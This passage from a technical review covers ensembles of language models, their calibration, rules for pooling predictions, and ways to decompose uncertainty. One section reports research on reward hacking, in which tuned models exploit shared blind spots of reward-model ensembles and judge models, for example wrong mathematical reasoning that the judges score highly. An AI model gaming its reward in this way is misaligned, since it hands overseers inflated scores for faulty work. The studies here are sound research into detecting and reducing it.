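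The gain from using this measure to choose an ensemble was also modest. Five-model ensembles chosen for diverse writing produced a correct majority answer on 72.4% of questions and a wrong one on 11.4%, compared with 71.6% and 12.7% for other ensembles of similar accuracy. Even in the diverse ensembles, about one majority answer in seven was wrong. When four members had to agree, the diverse ensembles answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered.

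Tieman and Markou found that, with accuracy held fixed, similarity of meaning between models' responses predicted shared wrong answers weakly or not at all. They took their prompts from the same collection as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), whose well-known *Artificial Hivemind* compared responses to open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. Responses from different models had average similarities of 71% to 82%, and the researchers warn that ensembles may lack diversity if their members share training and tuning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for that. These requests also have no correct answer, so models that respond alike aren't making the same mistake.

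### Whether models share a level of confidence

None of the studies above compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. The little evidence there is suggests that models differ more in how overconfident they are than in which kinds of questions make them overconfident.

In the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models still had very different calibration errors after tuning. Stated confidence also varies between models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six chat models tried to identify the answer written by a teenager, and their average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%. Confidence depended much more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Three of the six were more confident when they were wrong. The task was unusual, so the figures may not apply to factual questions.

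Models have more in common when compared across sets of questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were consistently underconfident on two easy sets, and their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. An average of such models would still be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. But the pattern doesn't require a common cause in training, because any model whose confidence responds too little to difficulty will show it.

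### Members tuned the same way

A developer who preference-tunes one base model several times would get ensemble members with the same pretraining, and probably the same preference data. Their predictions would vary at least as much as those from repeated runs of a single tuned model. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude and Llama predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the errors for the worst-represented group.

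Goel and colleagues provide some evidence on whether tuning makes separate models more alike. They compared Falcon3 7B with two models from other developers and with Falcon3 Mamba, which has the same developer but a different architecture. The "instruct" versions are the models after all their tuning. Llama's instruct version had DPO as well as instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

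| Pair | CAPA, base | CAPA, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 and Falcon3 Mamba | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar tuning data. But CAPA also rises when models become more confident, even if their answers stay the same. For example, two models might always choose the same answer as each other on four-option questions and be right half the time. If both give that answer a probability of 40% and each other option 20%, their CAPA is 0.04. If both give it 97% and each other option 1%, their CAPA is 0.91. Tuning is known to concentrate probability in this way, so the table doesn't show that the tuned models make more of the same mistakes.

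The closest controlled evidence comes from the reward models used in RLHF. A reward model can overrate a bad answer, much as a language model can be overconfident in a wrong one. Training with that reward model then rewards the language model for finding such answers, a problem called reward hacking. Researchers have tried to prevent this by combining several reward models.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) designed their ensembles to separate variety that comes from pretraining from variety that comes from fine-tuning. They pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, which were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They formed some ensembles from five models with different pretraining seeds, and others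 from models that shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and a single reward model or an ensemble of them chose the best. A larger reward model then judged whether the chosen summary was better than one from the original language model. It was better in 85.3% of comparisons on average for the largest single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Changing only the fine-tuning seed gave less than half of the improvement. When one reward model chose an answer and overrated it, others with the same pretraining also overrated it, while those with different pretraining gave it a lower score.

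Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant with three of the five reward models, or with the ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble was used to train for summary quality. When the goal was factual accuracy, all the reward models favoured short summaries with fewer numbers. The tuned language models had moved so far from the preference data that the reward models were all extrapolating in the same direction.

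Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable conclusion with five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Besides using the mean score, they tried two more cautious methods: using the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Both cautious methods prevented reward hacking when the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, the methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The plain mean failed when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training data.

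Their setup made shared errors hard to see. A larger reward model replaced human judges, both to label the training data and to score the results, so any bias it passed on to the ensemble counted as correct. Random mislabelling also gives the members no consistent error to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, and they found more reward hacking when they replaced their usual evaluator with a language model not trained on those preferences.

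Later work mostly supports the view that ensemble members share errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble of reward models converges on their average reward, so independent errors cancel out but a shared bias remains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged the solutions of a model learning mathematics. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judges' scores kept rising, because it had found styles of wrong reasoning that most of the judges approved. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, replaced three full reward models with one model that had three small output layers, and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well, which suggests that the separately trained models had added little useful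 variety.

None of the cautious scoring methods helps when every member gives a bad answer the same high score. But these experiments measured the quality and style of answers, so they don't show how much the tuned models' calibration errors would overlap.

### A direct test of shared overconfidence

A direct test would start from one base model, instruction-tune it once, and then preference-tune it several times. Some runs would differ only in their random seed, some would use separate sets of preference pairs, and some would use different methods, such as DPO and PPO, on the same pairs. All the resulting models would answer the same new questions. For model m and question q, the signed calibration gap is

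gₘ(q) = cₘ(q) − yₘ(q)

where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average gap is the model's overconfidence, and the correlation between two models' gaps shows whether they rise and fall on the same questions.

This correlation can be misleading when calculated question by question. If two models always give 95% confidence, each model's gap is −5 points when it is right and 95 points when it is wrong, so the correlation between their gaps is just the correlation between their mistakes. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by grouping questions in advance, for example by subject, and taking each model's average confidence minus its accuracy within each group. They should calculate the two models' gaps from different halves of each group's questions, because a few unusually hard questions could otherwise raise both gaps and make the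 models look more alike than they are.

Researchers could subtract the gap of the instruction-tuned starting model, measured on the same half, to see what preference tuning added. They would also need to compare the average gaps, because correlation ignores constant differences. For example, the gaps of a model overconfident by 10 points in law and 20 in physics correlate perfectly with those of a model overconfident by 30 and 40. Finally, they would need to count how often the models gave the same wrong answer, since equally overconfident members can still form a calibrated ensemble if their mistakes differ.

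None of the studies above ran this experiment, and no one else seems to have published it. If the gaps matched closely across seeds but less closely across preference data, a developer would have a reason to collect separate data for each member. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, five at each of three sizes, so researchers could add pretraining seed to the comparison without paying for pretraining, the most expensive step.

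## Pooling rules and when to recalibrate

How a developer should combine the predictions of ensemble members also depends on whether the members rely on the same evidence. Their agreement justifies more confidence than any of them has alone if their evidence is independent, but not if it is the same. A fixed rule combines the predictions the same way in both cases, so most ensembles need a correction fitted on labelled data.

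### Five ways to combine the same predictions

Suppose four ensemble members estimate the chance that a proposed answer is right as 95%, 90%, 80% and 40%. The table shows the results of five pooling rules. The logit of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)], and σ converts a logit back into a probability.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Average the probabilities | 76% |
| Logarithmic pool | Average the logits, then apply σ | 82% |
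| Majority vote | Share of members above 50% | 75% |
| Minimum | Lowest probability | 40% |
| Learned combination | Weight the logits using labelled data, then apply σ | 62% |

The learned combination, also called stacking, is often a logistic regression. It computes σ(a + Σₘ bₘ logit(pₘ)), with the constants a and bₘ chosen to minimize NLL on labelled examples. The result is 62% if a is zero and the fourth member, being the most reliable, gets a weight bₘ of 0.4 while the others get 0.1 each.

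When every member favours the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool is at least as confident as the linear pool. Above 50%, each unit of logit adds less probability than the one before, so averaging the logits gives a higher probability than averaging the probabilities. The logarithmic pool is also more sensitive to extreme members. If the fourth member had given 0.1% instead of 40%, the linear pool would fall to 66%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 48% and reverse the answer. Preference-tuned models often give extreme probabilities to wrong answers, so one confident wrong member could outweigh three correct ones.

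On yes-or-no questions, both pools always give a probability between the lowest and highest member probabilities. A learned combination can fall outside that range because its weights don't have to sum to one.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are not extreme enough.

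An equally weighted average of calibrated yes-or-no forecasts is underconfident unless the forecasts are always identical. This follows from the score that Rahaman and Thiery use, because calibrated forecasts score zero and averaging subtracts twice their spread. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives the same amount, twice the expected disagreement, for a wider family of scores, including some for numerical forecasts.

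The right correction depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose an event has even odds beforehand, and two calibrated forecasters each give it an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, which is 94%. If both relied only on the same report, the second forecast adds no information and the answer stays at 80%. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 80% in either case.

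Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable constants, α and β. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, forecasters can fit these constants along with the members' weights by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing NLL. Setting both constants to 1 leaves the pool unchanged. Setting both to 3 raises 80% to 94%, the right answer for independent evidence in the example. Setting both to 0.5 lowers 80% to 70%, so the method can also correct overconfidence.

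When α and β are equal, the curve's neutral point is 50%, which can push a forecast in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) measures extremeness from the base rate instead. One of its examples is rain in Phoenix, which falls on about 10% of days, so the base odds are 1 to 9. If two forecasters with independent evidence each say 40%, each one's evidence multiplies those odds by six. Together they multiply the odds by 36, to 4 to 1, so the right forecast is 80%. A curve that sharpens away from 50% would give less than 40%. The same problem arises on a question with four answer options, where 40% for one option is well above the 25% expected by chance.

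Shared evidence can even make the average too confident. Lichtendahl and colleagues' simplest model is like predicting the next flip of a coin when every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen h heads in n flips should put the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). The right answer in the table is this formula applied to every flip that either forecaster saw.

| What the two forecasters saw | Their forecasts | Average | Right answer |
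|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate flips each, all heads | 75%, 75% | 75% | 83% |
| The same two flips, both heads | 75%, 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One shared flip (heads), one private flip each (heads and tails) | 75%, 50% | 62.5% | 60% |

In the last row, both forecasters count the shared flip, so it has too much influence on the average. The first row also shows that separate evidence doesn't always justify multiplying the odds. Multiplying them would give 90%, but even someone who knew the coin's exact bias would remain uncertain about the next flip.

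Studies of human forecasters fit this account. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites evidence that sharpening an average matters more when the forecasters have more varied information. Tetlock and Gardner found that sharpening gave little benefit to teams of skilled forecasters who shared information well. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* attributes this result to the overlap in what the forecasters knew.

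By the same reasoning, pooled predictions from several prompts to one language model should need little sharpening if each prompt gives calibrated answers, because the answers all draw on the same knowledge. Pooled predictions from different developers' models might need more. But preference-tuned models usually start out overconfident, which requires the opposite correction. A developer has to compare the pooled predictions with known answers to find out which effect is stronger.

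### Calibrating before or after pooling

A developer with labelled data can calibrate each member before averaging, or calibrate the average itself. The earlier example with four members shows the difference. Each member always gave its answer 95% confidence but was right only 69% of the time.

| | All four agree | One dissents |
|---|---|---|
| How often the ensemble is right | 80% | 60% |
| Average, no calibration | 95% | 72% |
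| Calibrate members to 69%, then average | 69% | 54% |
| Average, then divide logits by 1.63 | 80% | 58% |
| Soften members to 80%, then average | 80% | 62% |

Calibrating the members before averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident, while averaging first and then applying one temperature gives nearly the right figures. The method in the last row does almost as well, although it leaves every member overconfident by 11 points. Softening the members before pooling can therefore work if the developer chooses the temperature to calibrate the ensemble rather than each member.

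Experiments by Wu and Gales support this. They tested ensembles of neural networks that sorted images into 100 categories. The ensembles consistently reached their lowest ECE at a member temperature below the one that best calibrated the members themselves. They also compared three calibration methods, choosing the temperatures that minimized ECE on 5,000 validation images. The "six temperatures" method divides the averaged predictions into six confidence ranges and gives each its own temperature.

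| Network type | ECE, uncalibrated | Members scaled, then averaged | Averaged, then scaled | Averaged, six temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

Averaging before temperature scaling was slightly better throughout, but only LeNet's improvement was larger than the reported margins of error. For DenseNet-100, fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction by minimizing ECE lowered ECE but raised NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Minimizing NLL on the validation data instead would make an increase in NLL less likely.

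Wu and Gales also combined all four types of network, after calibrating each type's ensemble. The weighted average had an ECE of 0.022, and calibrating it again lowered this to 0.012. Calibrating the ensembles separately therefore didn't remove the need to calibrate their combination.

Rahaman and Thiery call averaging first and then fitting one temperature by minimizing NLL "pool-then-calibrate". They tested it on image classifiers trained on small datasets, where it could halve the ECE of an ordinary ensemble. One experiment used only 50 validation images, and more flexible methods overfitted sets this small because they had more constants to fit. Hua and colleagues also pooled before calibrating in their paraphrase ensemble.

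In March 2026, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado published a proof that averaging can destroy calibration. An average of calibrated forecasts can stay calibrated only if the chance of the event, given all the forecasts, depends on nothing but their average. Two members that both give 50% have the same average as two that give 90% and 10%, so recalibrating the average must treat both cases alike, even if the event is more likely in one. A learned combination can distinguish them because it uses each member's forecast.

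### Adjusting agreement and disagreement separately

A single temperature makes every prediction more confident or every prediction less confident. It can't fix an ensemble that is too cautious when its members agree and too confident when they disagree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, address this with a second constant. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide every member's logits by a constant c₁, as in temperature scaling.
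2. Average these logits over the members.
3. Multiply each member's distance from that average by a second constant, c₂. A value above 1 spreads the members apart, and a value below 1 brings them together.
4. Convert each member's new logits into probabilities and average them.
5. Repeat this for a grid of values of c₁ and c₂, and keep the pair with the lowest NLL on labelled data.

With fₘ for member m's original logits and f̄ for their average, the prediction is

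p = (1/M) Σₘ softmax([f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁)

where softmax is the function that converts logits into probabilities. The method needs only the members' output probabilities, because their logarithms can serve as logits.

Suppose two members answer two yes-or-no questions. On one question both give "yes" 88%, and on the other they give 95% and 73%.

| Constants | Members at 88% and 88% | Members at 95% and 73% |
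|---|---|---|
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1 (plain average) | 88% | 84% |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 | 88% | 63% |
| c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = 3 | 92% | 61% |

Tripling the spread leaves the first prediction alone and makes the second much less confident. Lowering c₁ then raises confidence where the members agree.

This formula reduces to a linear pool of members that share one temperature when c₂ is 1, and to a logarithmic pool with a temperature when c₂ is 0. Fitting c₂ to labelled data can therefore produce either rule or one that differs from both.

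Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on 12 text classification datasets, which covered six tasks with a full training set and a one-tenth-size version for each. The ensembles combined fine-tuned models such as GPT-2, BERT and T5, with 17 million to 770 million parameters, rather than preference-tuned chat models. They built each ensemble greedily, repeatedly adding the model that most reduced validation NLL until the ensemble had 5 or 50 members.

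With 50 members, JUCAL had a lower NLL than the uncalibrated and pool-then-calibrate versions on all 12 datasets, by up to 15%. With five members, it still beat both 50-member alternatives on most datasets, which would also save computing time. JUCAL also usually improved accuracy when the system could reject its least certain predictions, while temperature scaling after averaging had no effect on that measure.

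Heiss and colleagues used large labelled sets and leave chatbots to future work. JUCAL would probably help less with confident mistakes that preference-tuned members share. If all the members give a wrong answer nearly the same logits, multiplying the differences between members by c₂ changes almost nothing. Raising c₁ would lower confidence in the wrong answer, but also in right answers that the members agree on.

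### Learned combinations of prompt verdicts

*Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, by Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), provides more direct evidence on chat models. They used different prompts to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both preference-tuned, whether a summary was faithful to its source. Each prompt returned only a yes-or-no verdict. They learned a rule for combining three, five or nine verdicts into a probability, then calibrated that probability. For each test dataset, both steps used labelled examples from other datasets only.

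The best learned method beat a majority vote on all four test sets, by 0.8 to 5.6 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries). These gains are optimistic because Chandler and colleagues compared more than a dozen methods and reported the best one for each test set.

The calibration results show the effect of ignoring shared evidence when pooling. The table gives ECE on AggreFact-XSum, a set of news summaries, before the calibration step.

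| Method | 3 prompts | 5 prompts | 9 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.092 | 0.159 | 0.215 |
| LabelModel | 0.147 | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Logistic regression | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.066 |

Naive Bayes multiplies the evidence from the verdicts as if the verdicts were independent, like the calculation that turned two forecasts of 80% into 94%. LabelModel estimates each prompt's reliability from the pattern of agreement between prompts, and was the most accurate method more often than any other. Both were worse calibrated with five or nine prompts than with three, probably because they counted the same evidence several times. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can give less weight to prompts that repeat each other.

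Chandler and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which replaces a score z with σ(az + b) and fits a and b on labelled data. For a yes-or-no prediction, temperature scaling changes only the slope, a. The constant b can also correct a model that leans towards "yes" or "no" on every question. The table shows how Platt scaling affected LabelModel and how many of the 14 learned methods had a higher ECE afterwards.

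| Test set | LabelModel, ECE before | LabelModel, ECE after | Methods made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-XSum | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0 |
| AggreFact-CNN/DM | 0.159 | 0.085 | 6 |
| TofuEval MediaSum | 0.118 | 0.149 | 10 |
| TofuEval MeetingBank | 0.188 | 0.019 | 6 |

Platt scaling reduced ECE every time on the first set but increased it in 22 of the 56 cases overall. Some of those increases may be noise, since several test sets were small. But on MediaSum, which contains interview summaries, a correction learned from other kinds of summary made calibration worse for most methods.

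### Taking the lowest estimate

A developer without labelled data might choose a cautious rule, such as taking the minimum estimate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this rule on three commercial coding models whose training goes beyond instruction tuning: GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, and another did so after inspecting the finished code. GPT succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude on 27% and Gemini on 22%.

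| Estimate | GPT, ECE | GPT, AUROC | Claude, ECE | Claude, AUROC | Gemini, ECE | Gemini, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| After the work | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Maximum | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

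Taking the minimum of the estimates made before and after the work, instead of the later estimate alone, cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. But GPT's earlier estimate already had an ECE of 0.35, so the minimum improved on the better of its two estimates by only 0.03. Gemini's earlier estimates averaged 99%, so the minimum was nearly the same as the later estimate and ECE barely improved.

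Taking the minimum of the two estimates improved calibration by lowering confidence. It did not separate successes from failures any better, and its AUROC for GPT and Claude was slightly below that of either estimate alone. The maximum had the worst calibration but the highest AUROC for both models, so a developer who could recalibrate might prefer it. But with only 100 tasks, the margins of error on AUROC exceed ±0.1, which is wide enough to cover these differences.

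The minimum also falls as the ensemble grows, regardless of how overconfident the members are. If members' estimates are independent and spread evenly between 60% and 100%, the expected minimum is 73% with two members and 64% with ten. Taking the minimum may therefore work well for two estimates but make a larger ensemble underconfident.

Other corrections reduced overconfidence more. When Kaddour and colleagues told the copy inspecting the finished code to look for bugs before estimating, ECE was 0.30 for GPT, 0.24 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Platt scaling lowered GPT's ECE to 0.01 without a second estimate. That figure is probably optimistic, because the success rate over 100 tasks has a standard error of almost five points. A low ECE also doesn't mean the estimates separate successes from failures.

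### Labelled data and new questions

Equal averages, majority votes and the minimum need no labelled data. Temperature scaling fits one constant, while Platt scaling and JUCAL fit two. Logistic regression fits an intercept and a weight for each member, so it needs more data as the ensemble grows. BayesPE also needed several tens of labelled examples to learn its weights.

Even to fit a single constant, a developer needs more labelled data to correct smaller errors. If an ensemble is right about 70% of the time, 50 labelled answers give its accuracy with a standard error of 6.5 points, and 500 answers reduce that to 2 points. With 50 answers, a developer can detect overconfidence of 20 points, but a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

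Recalibrating with a flexible curve can make predictions worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado combined a logistic regression and a random forest to predict credit risk, using both a simple average and a learned combination. They then recalibrated the results with a curve that could take almost any rising shape. On the test data, this raised the average's NLL from 0.52 to 0.75 and the learned combination's from 0.52 to 0.63. Before recalibration, the learned combination had no better NLL than the average, despite using more information.

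More labelled data of the same kind doesn't fix calibration on new kinds of questions. Most of the temperatures that Xiao and colleagues fitted, for example, helped less on a different exam. JUCAL could in principle adapt better, because it lowers confidence more where ensemble members disagree, and they may disagree more on unfamiliar questions. Heiss and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data, but their text experiments used the same datasets for calibration and testing.

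Neither correction helps if the members keep agreeing while their accuracy falls. In the four-member example, a temperature of 1.63 gives unanimous answers 80% confidence. If harder questions reduced the accuracy of those answers to 60%, the ensemble would still give them 80% confidence. Labelling 100 unanimous answers to the new questions would be enough to reveal a drop that large, because the standard error would be about five points.

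## Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by disagreement

Pooling reduces an ensemble's predictions to one probability, which doesn't show why the ensemble is unsure. The model may lack a fact, which a developer can let it look up, or the question may have two meanings, in which case the user has to say which one they meant. Comparing each member's prediction with the average can help tell these cases apart, but how to interpret the comparison depends on how the members differ.

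### Splitting the entropy of an average

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. In bits, it is

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

It is zero when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of member m's prediction from the average p̄ is

KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ pₘ(k) − Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ p̄(k)

The first sum is −H(pₘ). Averaging over the members replaces pₘ with p̄ in the second sum, which then contributes H(p̄). Rearranging gives the same sum as Collaborative Entropy with equal weights:

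H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The total uncertainty is therefore the members' average entropy plus their disagreement. For two members, the disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which MUSE also uses. The disagreement is also the mutual information between the answer and the member, which is the expected drop in the answer's entropy from learning which member made the prediction.

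| Two members' probabilities for "yes" | Average | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If two ensemble members both give a class 50% probability, their average is the same as if one gave it 99% and the other 1%. A temperature fitted to the average therefore treats both cases alike, whereas JUCAL can scale the disagreement between members separately.

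Researchers usually treat average entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this entropy-based approach as arguably the most common in machine learning. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. Training pushes every ensemble member towards the true distribution of answers. If they all reach it, they make the same prediction, and the only remaining entropy comes from the data. If they fail, members with different initial weights should make different predictions.

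A single model's token probabilities can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. A probability of 50% may reflect a random outcome, such as a coin toss, or the model's lack of knowledge about a fact.

### What the members vary

Disagreement measures only how much the prediction depends on whatever differs between the members. If the members are adapters or separately trained models, disagreement reflects differences in what they learned. Even then, it is a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information between a large language model's answer and its weights, and five adapters are a small sample of the weights that would fit the data.

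Disagreement between reworded prompts can also indicate a fault in the model. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) argues that a network must be uncertain if similar prompts produce very different predictions, and *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes BayesPE's weighted prompts in the same way. The argument works if the prompts really are equivalent, because they then share one true distribution of answers, π. Splitting each member's error at the average gives

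(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ π) = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ π)

The last term is never negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as their disagreement, and it can be much larger. If the model names Sydney as Australia's capital under every wording, the disagreement is zero and all of the error is in the last term.

When the prompts differ in meaning, they no longer share one π, so their predictions can differ and all be correct. Hou and colleagues use this disagreement to measure ambiguity.

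### Clarifying the question

Their method, input clarification ensembling, keeps the model fixed and varies the meaning of the question:

1. Ask a language model to write clarifications of the input. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US".
2. Add each clarification to the original question and sample several answers.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing and use each group's share as its probability.
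4. Average the distributions and split the entropy as before.

Suppose the clarifications are the US and France, and for each country the model gives one name 90% and another 10%, with no name appearing twice. The total uncertainty is 1.47 bits. Disagreement accounts for 1 bit, because the user could have meant either country. The average entropy of 0.47 bits is the model's remaining uncertainty once the country is specified. The labels are now reversed, with disagreement aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. Hou and colleagues add that the remainder is epistemic only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty.

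They tested the method on gpt-3.5-turbo, a preference-tuned chat model, with ten samples per distribution. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of search queries that annotators had checked for multiple meanings. The table gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguity, which is the chance that an ambiguous input scores higher than an unambiguous one.

| Score | Ambiguous questions | Ambiguous instructions |
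|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model about ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Average entropy over five example sets | 0.536 | not tested |
| Disagreement between generated clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Disagreement between the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Clarification was the only approach that clearly beat chance on the questions. Most of the remaining difficulty was in writing good clarifications, since replacing GPT-4's with the dataset's own raised AUROC to 0.898. A small Llama model fine-tuned to write them reached 0.671. Even questions labelled unambiguous had an average disagreement of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones, so the generated clarifications sometimes introduced differences that the annotators had not seen. The instructions were easier, which Hou and colleagues attribute to their more explicit ambiguities.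 ChatGPT wrote the instructions, which may also have helped GPT-4, a closely related model, guess what they could mean.

The standard split may be unreliable when the ensemble members are prompts. When the prompts differed in their worked examples, the average entropy was 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Hou and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind the split doesn't apply here, because giving a model new examples doesn't train it towards the true distribution.

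Hou and colleagues also used total uncertainty to detect wrong answers, with rephrased questions as the clarifications. AUROC on 200 search queries was 0.723, compared with 0.697 for the example sets and 0.638 for repeated answers. On school mathematics, the three figures were between 0.882 and 0.897. They did not report calibration error.

### Randomness that remains after clarification

Some questions have uncertain answers however clearly the user asks them. A perfect model would give heads 50% for a fair coin, and input clarification ensembling would count that whole bit as epistemic. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object that this would send a developer to improve a model that is already perfect. They combine several models with several clarifications and split the total into three:

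- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of one model's answer to one clarified question.
- Specification uncertainty is the disagreement between one model's answers to different clarifications, averaged over the models.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the models after each has averaged over the clarifications.

Suppose two models, each certain of its answers, name the same US president but different French presidents. The total uncertainty is 1.5 bits, of which 1 bit is specification uncertainty and 0.5 bits is epistemic, with no remainder.

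Each model averages over the clarifications first, which can hide some disagreements between models. If one model answers "yes" to the first reading of a question and "no" to the second, and another does the reverse, both average to 50%. The estimated epistemic uncertainty is then zero, even though the models disagree on both readings.

Vashurin and colleagues tested four multimodal chat models from different developers, using GPT-5.6 Luna to write five clarifications per input. In one task, they deleted the key information from a passage and measured how well each score distinguished damaged passages from intact ones. In the other, they measured how well each score identified ambiguous AmbigQA questions. They then measured how well the scores detected the ensemble's wrong answers on intact passages and unambiguous questions. All results in the table are AUROC values.

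| Score | Damaged passages | Ambiguous questions | Errors, passages | Errors, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.787 | 0.602 | 0.546 | 0.723 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.540 | 0.535 | 0.708 | 0.720 |
| Epistemic | 0.523 | 0.440 | 0.673 | 0.543 |
| Total, no clarifications | 0.780 | 0.500 | 0.752 | 0.769 |

Specification uncertainty best predicted whether an input needed clarifying, although on damaged passages it barely beat the ordinary total, which can be computed without clarifications. The ordinary total was better than any of the three parts at finding wrong answers. The models' disagreement added little to it, since their average entropy alone had AUROCs of 0.744 on passages and 0.751 on questions. This is compatible with the gains Hamidieh and colleagues found from comparing different models, because their main score was also a total.

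Two ensembles of Gemma chat models fine-tuned on AmbigQA gave similar results. Specification uncertainty detected ambiguous questions with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.67, while epistemic uncertainty scored about 0.54 and 0.55.

### Adapters during fine-tuning

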